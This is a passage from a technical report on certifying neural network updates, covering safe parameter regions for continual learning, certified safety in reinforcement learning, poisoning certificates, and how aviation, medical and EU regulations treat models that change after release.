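| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

InterContiNet therefore performs about as well as methods without guarantees, though its 40.7% accuracy in the class-incremental setting is far below that of joint training. Wołczyk and colleagues attribute part of its lead over EWC in that setting to the network having all ten outputs from the start. The guarantee also depends on these outputs being fixed in advance. If a developer adds an eleventh class later, the original proof doesn't limit its score, which could exceed all the others on old images.

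On CIFAR-10, the gap to LwF was much larger. In the task-incremental setting, LwF reached 93.0%, InterContiNet 72.6% and EWC 67.3%. The network was AlexNet, an older design without batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values using running averages of the data. Nobody can predict those averages for future tasks, so the interval proof can cover batch normalisation only if the developer freezes them.

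### Searching for the largest region

InterContiNet accepts the first box that meets its accuracy target. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead look for the largest one, since a larger region contains at least as good a model for any new task. They call a safe region around the current parameters a locally invariant domain. With T for the region and τ for the error threshold, the problem is to

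maximise size(T), subject to error(θ) ≤ τ for every θ in T.

Solving this for regions of any shape is intractable, so they restrict T to boxes and replace the worst error with an upper bound from interval arithmetic. They then search for a high point of

size(T) + λ·(τ − error bound over T),

where λ ≥ 0 works like a price for breaking the limit. The algorithm alternates between two steps. One adjusts the sides of the box to raise the whole expression. The other raises λ if the error bound is above τ and lowers it if there is room to spare. The number of correct answers changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so during the search the algorithm uses the average probability of the correct class instead. It computes the final floor from real accuracy, so a poor search can produce a small region but not a false floor for the data used.

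The largest box isn't always the most useful. In the example network, the largest box by volume that the interval proof allows has allowances of 0.056 for the first weight, 0.167 for the second and 0.083 for the bias. Its volume is a third more than that of the box with equal allowances of 0.083. But updates within it can lower the margin at (1, 0.6) by only 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the equal box, because most of the extra freedom goes to the second weight, which affects the margin least.

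Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw the same thing in their search. The boxes in which the model could learn the second task best appeared early, and later boxes grew mostly in weights that had little influence on the output. They therefore save boxes at regular intervals during the search. When an update arrives, they project it onto whichever saved box is nearest or gives the lowest loss on the new data.

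After several tasks, the parameters must stay inside every task's region, so the method intersects the boxes. The current parameters lie in all of them, so the intersection is never empty, but it can become too small for the network to learn anything more. If the developer has stored some old data, they can search for a new region around the current parameters that satisfies the limits for all the tasks at once, and this region may extend beyond the old intersection.

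A developer may also have a few examples of the next task, such as reviews in a language the product will soon support. This lookahead data can be used to identify the weights that task needs, and the search can give those weights more room. On Split MNIST in the class-incremental setting, a plain region let the network reach only 20% accuracy on the second pair of digits. Always answering with one of the two new digits would score about 50%. Freezing the 82.5% of weights that mattered least for the new digits, and searching for a region over the rest, raised accuracy to 73%. Without lookahead data, the best result was 39%, and it varied greatly between runs.

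Freezing weights reduces the region's number of dimensions, makes the region easier to find, and can lengthen its remaining sides. But this only works if the right weights are frozen. With lookahead data and 95% of the weights frozen, accuracy on the new digits fell to 7% or less.

The whole procedure took 43 seconds on two tasks of Split MNIST, including 13 seconds to search for the region. Ordinary training took 16 seconds, and InterContiNet took 70.

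### How much of the model can move

On Split MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues let every layer of a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer change. The method matched the usual continual learning methods in the easy task-incremental setting and was competitive in the two harder settings, with a lower bound on its accuracy throughout. Stored data improved the results further in the harder settings, but the largest buffer held 15,000 images, a quarter of MNIST's training set.

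The CIFAR-10 experiments were much more limited. The study first trained all the parameters of a pretrained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on the first task. For later tasks, the main text describes updating only the final linear layer, while the appendix describes a small network on top of ResNet18's outputs. Either way, the rest of the network stayed fixed. The method again did about as well as its rivals, and better in the domain-incremental setting, although its guaranteed minimum accuracy was below the accuracy the other methods actually reached.

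The text experiments also updated only a linear layer. Five commercial or open models, which stayed fixed, turned each text into an embedding. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained the layer to recognise hate speech in one data set of online comments, found a safe region for it, and then adapted it to five other collections, including one built around emoji. In a second experiment, they adapted a layer trained to judge the sentiment of English texts to other languages. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than without the constraint, and the floors for the original task were high enough to be useful.

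These results don't show that anyone can certify updates to a language model's own parameters. A two-class linear layer on OpenAI's 3,072-number embedding has about 6,000 parameters, while the models that produce such embeddings have millions or billions.

A final linear layer is also the easiest case for interval arithmetic, which gives the exact worst case for any single text because the layer's inputs are fixed and each weight appears only once. The lower bound on accuracy can still be too low, because different texts have different worst cases. Suppose one text has a margin of 0.2 for class A, another has a margin of 0.2 for class B, and only the bias can move, by up to 0.3. Raising the bias can make one answer wrong and lowering it can make the other wrong, but no model in the region gets both wrong. Because the method checks each text separately and either one can fail, it gives a lower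 bound of 0% instead of 50%.

The problem is more serious in deeper networks, because a small interval on a first-layer weight widens the bounds on every later layer. The search therefore lets the early layers change very little and gives most of the freedom to the last ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers of a deep network can become effectively frozen. The network may then be unable to learn a task that needs new features, such as reading medical scans after training on photographs, even though the region is large overall.

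They also found that a network trained on its first two classes is often so confident in them that its parameters must change a lot before it can give any other answer. They therefore penalize confident answers on random noise during training. The guarantee holds however the model was trained, but the developer may need to prepare for later updates from the start to leave the model useful room to learn.

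### Which data support the accuracy floor

A floor for future images requires a sample that was not used to train the network or find the region. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that InterContiNet's floors apply to the training images.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticise InterContiNet for ignoring sampling error. They define safety over the whole distribution and call for a held-out sample. However, their algorithm as written draws one data set per task and uses it both to train the network and to search for the region. Their account of the experiments doesn't show that they checked the floors on separate images, so it is safest to treat the floors as proofs about only the data used in the search.

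To fix this, the developer can draw fresh labelled images once the region is final and count those that every model in the region provably classifies correctly. MNIST has about 2,000 test images for each pair of digits, so with a failure probability of 1%, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.4 percentage points. One test covers every model in the region, even one that an attacker picks after seeing the test images, because an image counts only if all of them provably classify it correctly. The Split MNIST runs saved ten regions, one every 20 steps, and a floor that holds for all ten needs a margin of 4.2 points.

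Replay makes the correction larger. When the method recomputes a region from stored data, it draws only 200 examples per task, which gives a margin of 10.7 points even if the examples are fresh. It can also repeat the search up to seven times per task with the same buffer, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for that reuse.

### Safe actions in a grid world

An average is a weak guarantee for a robot, because one wrong action can matter more than hundreds of right ones. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies safe regions to reinforcement learning, in which a network, called a policy, learns by trial and error which action to take in each state of its surroundings. The aim is for the policy to learn a new task without ever becoming unsafe on the old one.

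The method, SafeAdapt, starts from safety labels for the old task's actions and states. An action is unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading directly to a forbidden state, such as a hole in the ice. A state is safety-critical if at least one action there is unsafe. SafeAdapt lists all the safety-critical states and searches for the largest box of parameters for which the policy's top-scoring action is safe in every listed state. It then trains on the new task with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and projects the parameters back into the box after each step.

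The search needs a condition with a gradient, so SafeAdapt uses the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has M safe actions and their total is above M/(M + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(M + 1). The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(M + 1), so the most likely action is safe. With three safe actions out of four, the total has to exceed 75%.

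Below that threshold, the policy can become unsafe even as the total rises. Suppose two safe actions have probabilities of 45% and 15%, and one unsafe action has 40%. The policy chooses the most probable action, which is safe. If the probabilities change to 38%, 23% and 39%, the safe total rises from 60% to 61%, but the policy now chooses the unsafe action. The search therefore has to enforce the threshold, not just increase the total.

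Frozen Lake is a grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The second task moves the holes. The results for a 4 × 4 grid are averages over ten training runs:

| Policy | Old task: critical states with a safe action | Old task: episodes without a fall | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unrestricted training | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
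| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

EWC chose a safe action in 94% of critical states, but the agent still fell in 40% of its episodes, because one unsafe action on its usual path is enough to make it fall. On an 8 × 8 grid, SafeAdapt stayed perfectly safe on the old task, but its success rate on the new task dropped to 88%, while the two unprotected methods still reached 100%.

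In the second environment, Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. SafeAdapt again kept every critical state safe, but its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted training. The certificate covers only the avoidance of poisoned apples, so an agent can satisfy it without collecting any good ones. Anisimov and colleagues state that the region may contain no policy that reaches the goal of either task.

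The proof depends on four assumptions. The states and actions must be finite, so that a program can list all the critical states. Every critical state must have at least one safe action. The original policy must already pass the threshold in every critical state, including those it never visits, so the experiments first fine-tune it on the safe actions. Finally, the deployed policy must always take its top-scoring action instead of sampling from its action probabilities.

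The second assumption lets labels based only on the next step guarantee safety indefinitely, because a safe action never leads to a hole and the next state always offers another safe action. The assumption fails for a car going too fast to stop before a wall. Its last few states have no safe action, and the mistake happened several seconds earlier, when every action still looked safe.

The labels also have to be right, and they describe only the old task. SafeAdapt gives no guarantee about holes in the new lake, and PPO tries random actions during training, so an agent learning in the real world could still fall while it adapts.

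A 4 × 4 lake has only 16 squares, so its critical states are easy to list, but a robot with a camera has far too many possible images to list. One possible extension is to let the inputs and the parameters vary together, as in the example network's square of radius 0.25. In that example, interval arithmetic lost more than half the safe allowance with only two inputs and three moving parameters. Anisimov and colleagues note that tighter methods such as CROWN could replace interval arithmetic but would require more computation, and they leave continuous states to future work.

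### SHIELD's condition for lasting robustness

*SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep a classifier robust to altered images as it learns a sequence of tasks. It uses a second network, a hypernetwork, to generate the classifier's weights, rather than confining the parameters to a box. Each task has its own short list of numbers, which the hypernetwork turns into a full set of weights for that task. Training uses interval bounds, and a penalty discourages changes to the weights that the hypernetwork generates for earlier tasks.

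SHIELD also trains on blends of two images, using a radius that is largest when the blend is close to one of the originals and shrinks to zero for an equal mixture. In the reported comparisons, this raises verified accuracy considerably over ordinary interval training.

The study's main theorem concerns an image that has an interval certificate when the network finishes learning its task. Let M be the certified margin, and let Δ be the largest change in any class score that later training causes at that image. The theorem states that the robustness certificate survives if

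Δ ≤ M/2.

The reasoning is that the correct class's score can fall by at most Δ and a rival's can rise by at most Δ. But the theorem measures Δ only at the unaltered image, while the certificate covers every input around it, where the scores can change much more.

The example network is a counterexample. Intervals certify it at (1, 1) for a radius of 0.25. If later training changes the weight on the second neuron from −1 to −3, no score changes at (1, 1), so Δ is zero and the condition holds. But as the earlier retraining example showed, the network then misclassifies (1.25, 0.75), which is inside the radius.

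A correct version would define Δ as the largest change over all inputs within the radius. Finding an upper limit on that change is a verification problem about as hard as certifying the updated network directly.

Training doesn't enforce the condition in either form. Krukowski and colleagues call enforcement computationally prohibitive and rely on the penalty to keep changes small. After the last task, they checked how many of the originally certified samples met the condition. On average, 97.7% did on Permuted MNIST, which shuffles the pixels differently for each task, 95.6% on Rotated MNIST and 99.0% on Split CIFAR-100. Because meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that a certificate survives, these percentages show that scores at the original images changed little, not how many certificates survived.

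Krukowski and colleagues also used interval bounds to prove robustness for the final networks, and plotted the share of test images that they could certify. For the model trained on blended images, that share was close to clean accuracy. These certificates come from a fresh verification of the final weights, so they don't depend on the theorem.

The headline figures are attack results. On Split CIFAR-100, SHIELD with blended images had a clean accuracy of 67.5% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 63.1%, compared with 36.6% for the best earlier method. But its accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method was only 46.5%. Athalye and colleagues list it as a warning sign when a one-step attack does more damage than a stronger one. Krukowski and colleagues attribute this result to a mismatch between the attack radius and the training radius. That would explain the pattern if the one-step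 attack had a larger radius than AutoAttack, but then the two figures wouldn't be comparable.

SHIELD's main results are also for the task-incremental setting. When SHIELD isn't given the task, it runs the weights for every task and picks the most confident answer, and its clean accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 falls to 23.1%. A certificate for one task's classifier doesn't cover the choice between classifiers, so an attacker could change the answer by making a different task's classifier more confident.

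### Bounding the training process instead

All the methods so far choose where the parameters may go. Another line of work computes where they could end up if someone has tampered with the training data, an attack known as poisoning. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, treat training and prediction as one long calculation and bound its result. They suppose that an attacker can change every value in the training images by a small amount ε:

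1. Replace each training value with an interval of half-width ε.
2. Run the network on these intervals to get intervals for the scores, the loss and the gradient.
3. Update the parameters with the interval gradient, so that each parameter becomes an interval too.
4. Repeat for every training step. The final box contains every model that the attacker could have caused.
5. Run this whole family of models on a test image, which the attacker may also have altered. If all possible scores favour the same class, neither kind of tampering can change the answer.

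The result is a deterministic certificate that covers training and use together. It is much harder to get than a certificate for one finished network, because the bounds must hold through thousands of updates.

Interval bounds can loosen quickly even with a single parameter θ. Suppose the loss is θ²/2, so the gradient is θ, and the step size is 0.1. Each step multiplies θ by 0.9, so a range from 0.9 to 1.1 shrinks to one from 0.81 to 0.99. Interval arithmetic instead gives a range from 0.79 to 1.01, because it treats the parameter and its gradient as unrelated. The computed width grows by 10% per step while the true width shrinks by 10%, so after 100 steps the computed range is more than 2,700 wide and the true width is close to zero.

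Lorenz and colleagues also describe defences that don't follow the training process. One, by Levine and Feizi, uses a fixed rule to divide the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Each example an attacker adds falls into one part, so it can change only one vote. If 60 of 100 models answer A and 40 answer B, nine added examples leave at least 51 votes for A, so the answer is certified against nine. This defence covers large changes to a few examples, while FullCert covers small changes to all of them. Anisimov and colleagues cite work by Sosnin, Müller and colleagues that also uses certified parameter regions to prove robustness to changes in the training data.

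A poisoning certificate requires a known data set, a fixed training procedure and a limit on the tampering, so it can't cover a customer's later fine-tuning on data that nobody has seen yet. A safe region covers this case because projection moves the model's parameters back into the region after any update that leaves it, whether the data are clean, poisoned or chosen by an attacker who watches the model learn. The attacker could still stop the model from learning the new task, or teach it something harmful that the certified property doesn't cover.

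Regions are also easy to check. A provider could publish the limits along with the model, and anyone could confirm that a fine-tuned copy still has the certified property by comparing each parameter with its two limits, without data or a verifier. The customer has to cooperate, though, because anyone who downloads the model can train it without the projection.

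## Official approval of models that change after release

In aviation and medicine, a provider needs an authority's permission before anyone uses its product, even if it has proved that the model inside is robust. Aviation authorities call this permission "certification", but it is a legal decision about a whole aircraft or device and its intended use, not a mathematical proof about the model. Officials base it on evidence about the design, the tests, the manufacturing and the people who will operate the product.

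A mathematical certificate can be part of that evidence. DO-178C is the main industry standard for airborne software, and its 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs if the proof method is sound. The authority then has to consider whether it can rely on the verifier. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that an AI-based tool needs qualification (a formal check that it is fit for its purpose) if a safety activity relies on its unchecked outputs. The tool may need no qualification if someone independently verifies all its outputs. Most verifiers are conventional programs rather than AI-based tools, but the same reasoning favours verifiers whose proofs can be confirmed by a small, separate checker.

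### Aviation: learned and learning systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats the two very differently.

A learned system can go through the usual approval process. The developer may collect data in service and train an improved version, but each new version must go through safety assurance again. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often developers can update, and wants assurance methods to include proportionate checks for revisions. Tools like IVAN, which reuse parts of an old proof, could reduce the work.

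Nobody can examine every version of a system that keeps learning, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards this as a research topic and suggests that such systems may need new regulations, such as active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. It has no settled way to approve them, though it does not ban them.

Even fixed networks fit poorly into the existing approval process, which calls for engineers to trace every low-level design decision back to a requirement for the aircraft. Nobody can do that for each of a network's thousands of weights. The FAA proposes extensive stress testing and says new assurance methods may include criteria for choosing formal methods. A certificate could partly provide this traceability. For instance, the proof of ACAS Xu's property 3 connects a network's weights to a stated requirement about head-on encounters.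 But each proof covers only one requirement, and many requirements for a vision system have no precise specification to prove.

In Europe, EASA's March 2024 guidance (Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning) covers models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, "but not online learning processes". EASA also limits how critical a model's function may be. Aviation grades software from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. For now, EASA will accept supervised learning only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D. One reason is that it does not yet have accepted ways to meet its hardest objectives at the higher levels. These objectives include generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. The statistical accuracy certificates described earlier provide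 such bounds if the sample represents real flights.

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and generative models to follow. The public comment period closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not published its responses as of September, and a second proposal will adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation.

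In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Reinforcement learning does not have to continue in use, because an agent can train in a simulator and then fly with fixed parameters. EASA's announcement does not list online learning among the additions, so a model that keeps learning in flight still seems to have no established route to approval in Europe or the United States.

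### NASA's adaptive F-15

Aircraft have nevertheless flown with neural networks that learn in the air. In the 2000s, NASA tested such networks on a modified F-15 fighter, aiming to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. In the second version of the system, a conventional controller calculated how to move the control surfaces so that the aircraft would respond like a reference model with good handling. A neural network learned from the remaining errors during flight and added corrections to the controller's commands.

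NASA engineers simulated damage by locking one of the horizontal tail surfaces in place. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that, with the network switched on, the aircraft's pitch response generally improved, but in roll it tended towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's delayed responses amplify each other.

A separate monitor, called a floating limiter, restricted the network's corrections:

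1. It passed each correction on unchanged while the correction stayed inside a window around recent values.
2. If the correction left the window, the limiter held it at the edge, let the window drift slowly towards it and started a counter.
3. If the correction stayed outside for too long, the system disconnected the network and returned to the conventional controller.

The pilot could also switch the network off. NASA researchers separately developed a tool that estimated how uncertain the network's output was during flight.

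The limiter restricted how fast the network could change the commands, so it could stop a sudden fault. It did not guarantee that the network would learn good corrections, and a bad correction that built up slowly enough could stay inside the window. The flights provide little evidence about passenger aircraft, because test pilots flew them under restricted conditions and could return to a working conventional controller.

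### Medical devices: plans for future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal route for planned updates. Normally, a manufacturer has to submit a medical device for review again before making a significant change. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new submission. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, describes the three parts of a plan:

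- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on images from another type of scanner. It states whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every device will get the same one. The device's intended use has to stay the same.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance.
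- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The manufacturer proposes accuracy thresholds and statistical tests that suit the device, and the FDA reviews them with the rest of the plan. The FDA sets no universal accuracy threshold. Each update then needs its own evaluation on test data kept separate from the training data. If the new version misses a criterion, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

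Suppose a plan requires 95% confidence that the updated device detects more than 85% of cases of a disease. With 200 independent positive cases, the updated device has to detect at least 179, or 89.5%. A device with a true detection rate of 90% would pass only about two times in three. The manufacturer can collect more cases or give a medical justification for a lower threshold. A similar test has to limit false alarms, because a device that labels every patient ill would pass the detection test.

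Caption Guidance, software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart, is an early example of a product with a plan for changes after release. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of the plan. Such plans usually lead to a series of fixed versions, each tested before release.

The guidance also allows automatic updates, but there is no well-documented case of an authorised device that continuously retrains itself on patient data. In 2019, the FDA described the AI devices it had authorised by then as typically "locked", meaning that the same input always gives the same result. Public summaries often contain little about how a model is updated, so such a device may exist without being publicly known.

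### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that decide who gets a loan. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must include the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used in its instructions for use. The system should be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and measures could include backups and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers should also guard against attacks such as adversarial examples and poisoned training data. Article 15 doesn't set a perturbation radius or a minimum accuracy.

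One clause requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. For example, a lending model that rejects everyone from one district gets no data on which of them would have repaid, so further training on its own loans can't correct the mistake. A robustness certificate would not reveal this problem, because a wrong rejection can also stay the same under small changes to the input.

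Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The description has to cover the changes to the system and its performance, and the technical measures that keep it compliant, so a provider can't get the exemption by simply stating that the model will learn.

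Aviation is a partial exception. Article 108 requires lawmakers to take the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 into account when writing aviation rules, so those requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly. Article 43 is in a different part of the Act, so its exemption for planned changes does not automatically apply to aircraft. EASA would have to create its own version.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those built into products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay. KAN's *Proposed amendments to the AI Act* explains that the harmonised standards that would turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones were still missing. The proposal tied the start to the availability of those standards, with final deadlines of 2 December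 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU's draft *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would amend the basic aviation regulation along with the AI Act. The 2024 dates remain the law except where an adopted amendment has replaced them, and providers can find the dates to plan for in the current consolidated text.

### A change plan compared with a safe parameter region

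A predetermined change control plan and a safe parameter region both set limits before the update is known. The plan specifies which kinds of change are allowed and what test results the new version must reach, but it doesn't limit the parameters. The region does limit them, and an update that stays inside the region keeps the certified property without further testing.

| Rule or guidance | Changes after release | Main evidence |
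|---|---|---|
| FAA, learned systems | Safety assurance for each new version | Stress tests, possibly formal methods |
| FAA, learning systems | No settled method | Still a research topic |
| EASA, Issue 02 | Model frozen at approval | Data checks, performance and robustness tests, generalisation bounds |
| FDA change plan | Planned changes without a new submission | Tests against criteria set in advance |
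| AI Act, Articles 15 and 43 | Planned changes without a new assessment | Stated accuracy, documented measures for robustness |

None of these rules requires a mathematical proof that a network is robust, which is understandable because verifiers can't handle many of the networks that companies want to use. The rules mostly call for tests and documentation, and a developer may offer a proof as additional evidence.

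Under a test-based plan, each update adds another chance that a test overstates the model's accuracy. Suppose a manufacturer releases an update every month and tests each one on 10,000 fresh cases, with a 1% chance that the test overstates accuracy by more than the allowed margin. The chance of at least one such error in a year can be as high as 12%. To keep it at 1% for the whole year, the manufacturer has to increase Hoeffding's margin from 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points. It also needs 120,000 labelled cases, because later models might adapt to a reused test set. For a safe region, by contrast, one sample of 10,000 cases supports a floor for every later update, as long as the data's distribution stays the same.

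A region can't replace the whole plan, though. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define a safe update without reference to how well the model does on the new task, so a model can stay inside its region and learn nothing useful. A device retrained for a new scanner would still need tests on images from that scanner. The region could serve as one of the plan's limits, with tests reserved for the new abilities.

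Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept such regions as safety evidence, so that developers would not need to revalidate a model completely after every update. They also propose using the regions to enforce terms of use for customers who fine-tune a model. A regulator would first have to decide whether the certified property matters for safety. For a network with millions of parameters, the available regions mostly allow changes only to the last layers.

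### Monitoring and rollback

Developers who can't prove much about a learning model usually monitor it in use and keep a fallback. In some control systems, this arrangement can make it possible to prove that the system is safe whatever the network learns. The fallback is a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor switches to it before the system reaches a state from which the fallback couldn't recover.

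Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a wall and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the switch to braking takes half a second and the car keeps its speed during that time, it covers another 10 metres, so the monitor has to take over at least 50 metres from the wall. The proof holds for any network, but it depends on the distance sensor, the braking figure and the assumption about speed. On a wet road where the brakes are half as effective, the car needs 90 metres, so a monitor set to 50 metres would act too late.

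This works because engineers can describe the danger in a few numbers and have a safe action available. A monitor for an image classifier can reject blurred pictures or refer low-confidence answers to a person, but it cannot easily detect a confident mistake, which may not show up until true labels arrive. In the earlier example, where the error rate rose to 10%, a single planned check needed about 1,100 labelled cases. At 50 labelled cases a day, collecting them takes 22 days, and the model makes about 110 errors in those cases alone.

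A robustness certificate applies to particular parameter values, so it holds again after a rollback to an earlier version if the developer restores those values exactly. The developer also has to restore everything else that affects the output, including the image preprocessing and any running averages the network uses. An accuracy certificate may no longer hold, because the data may have changed since the developer computed it.

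The old version may also contain the fault that the update was meant to fix. Rolling back only prevents further harm. A hospital can reinstall last month's model in minutes, but it still has to find the patients whom the faulty update classified as healthy.
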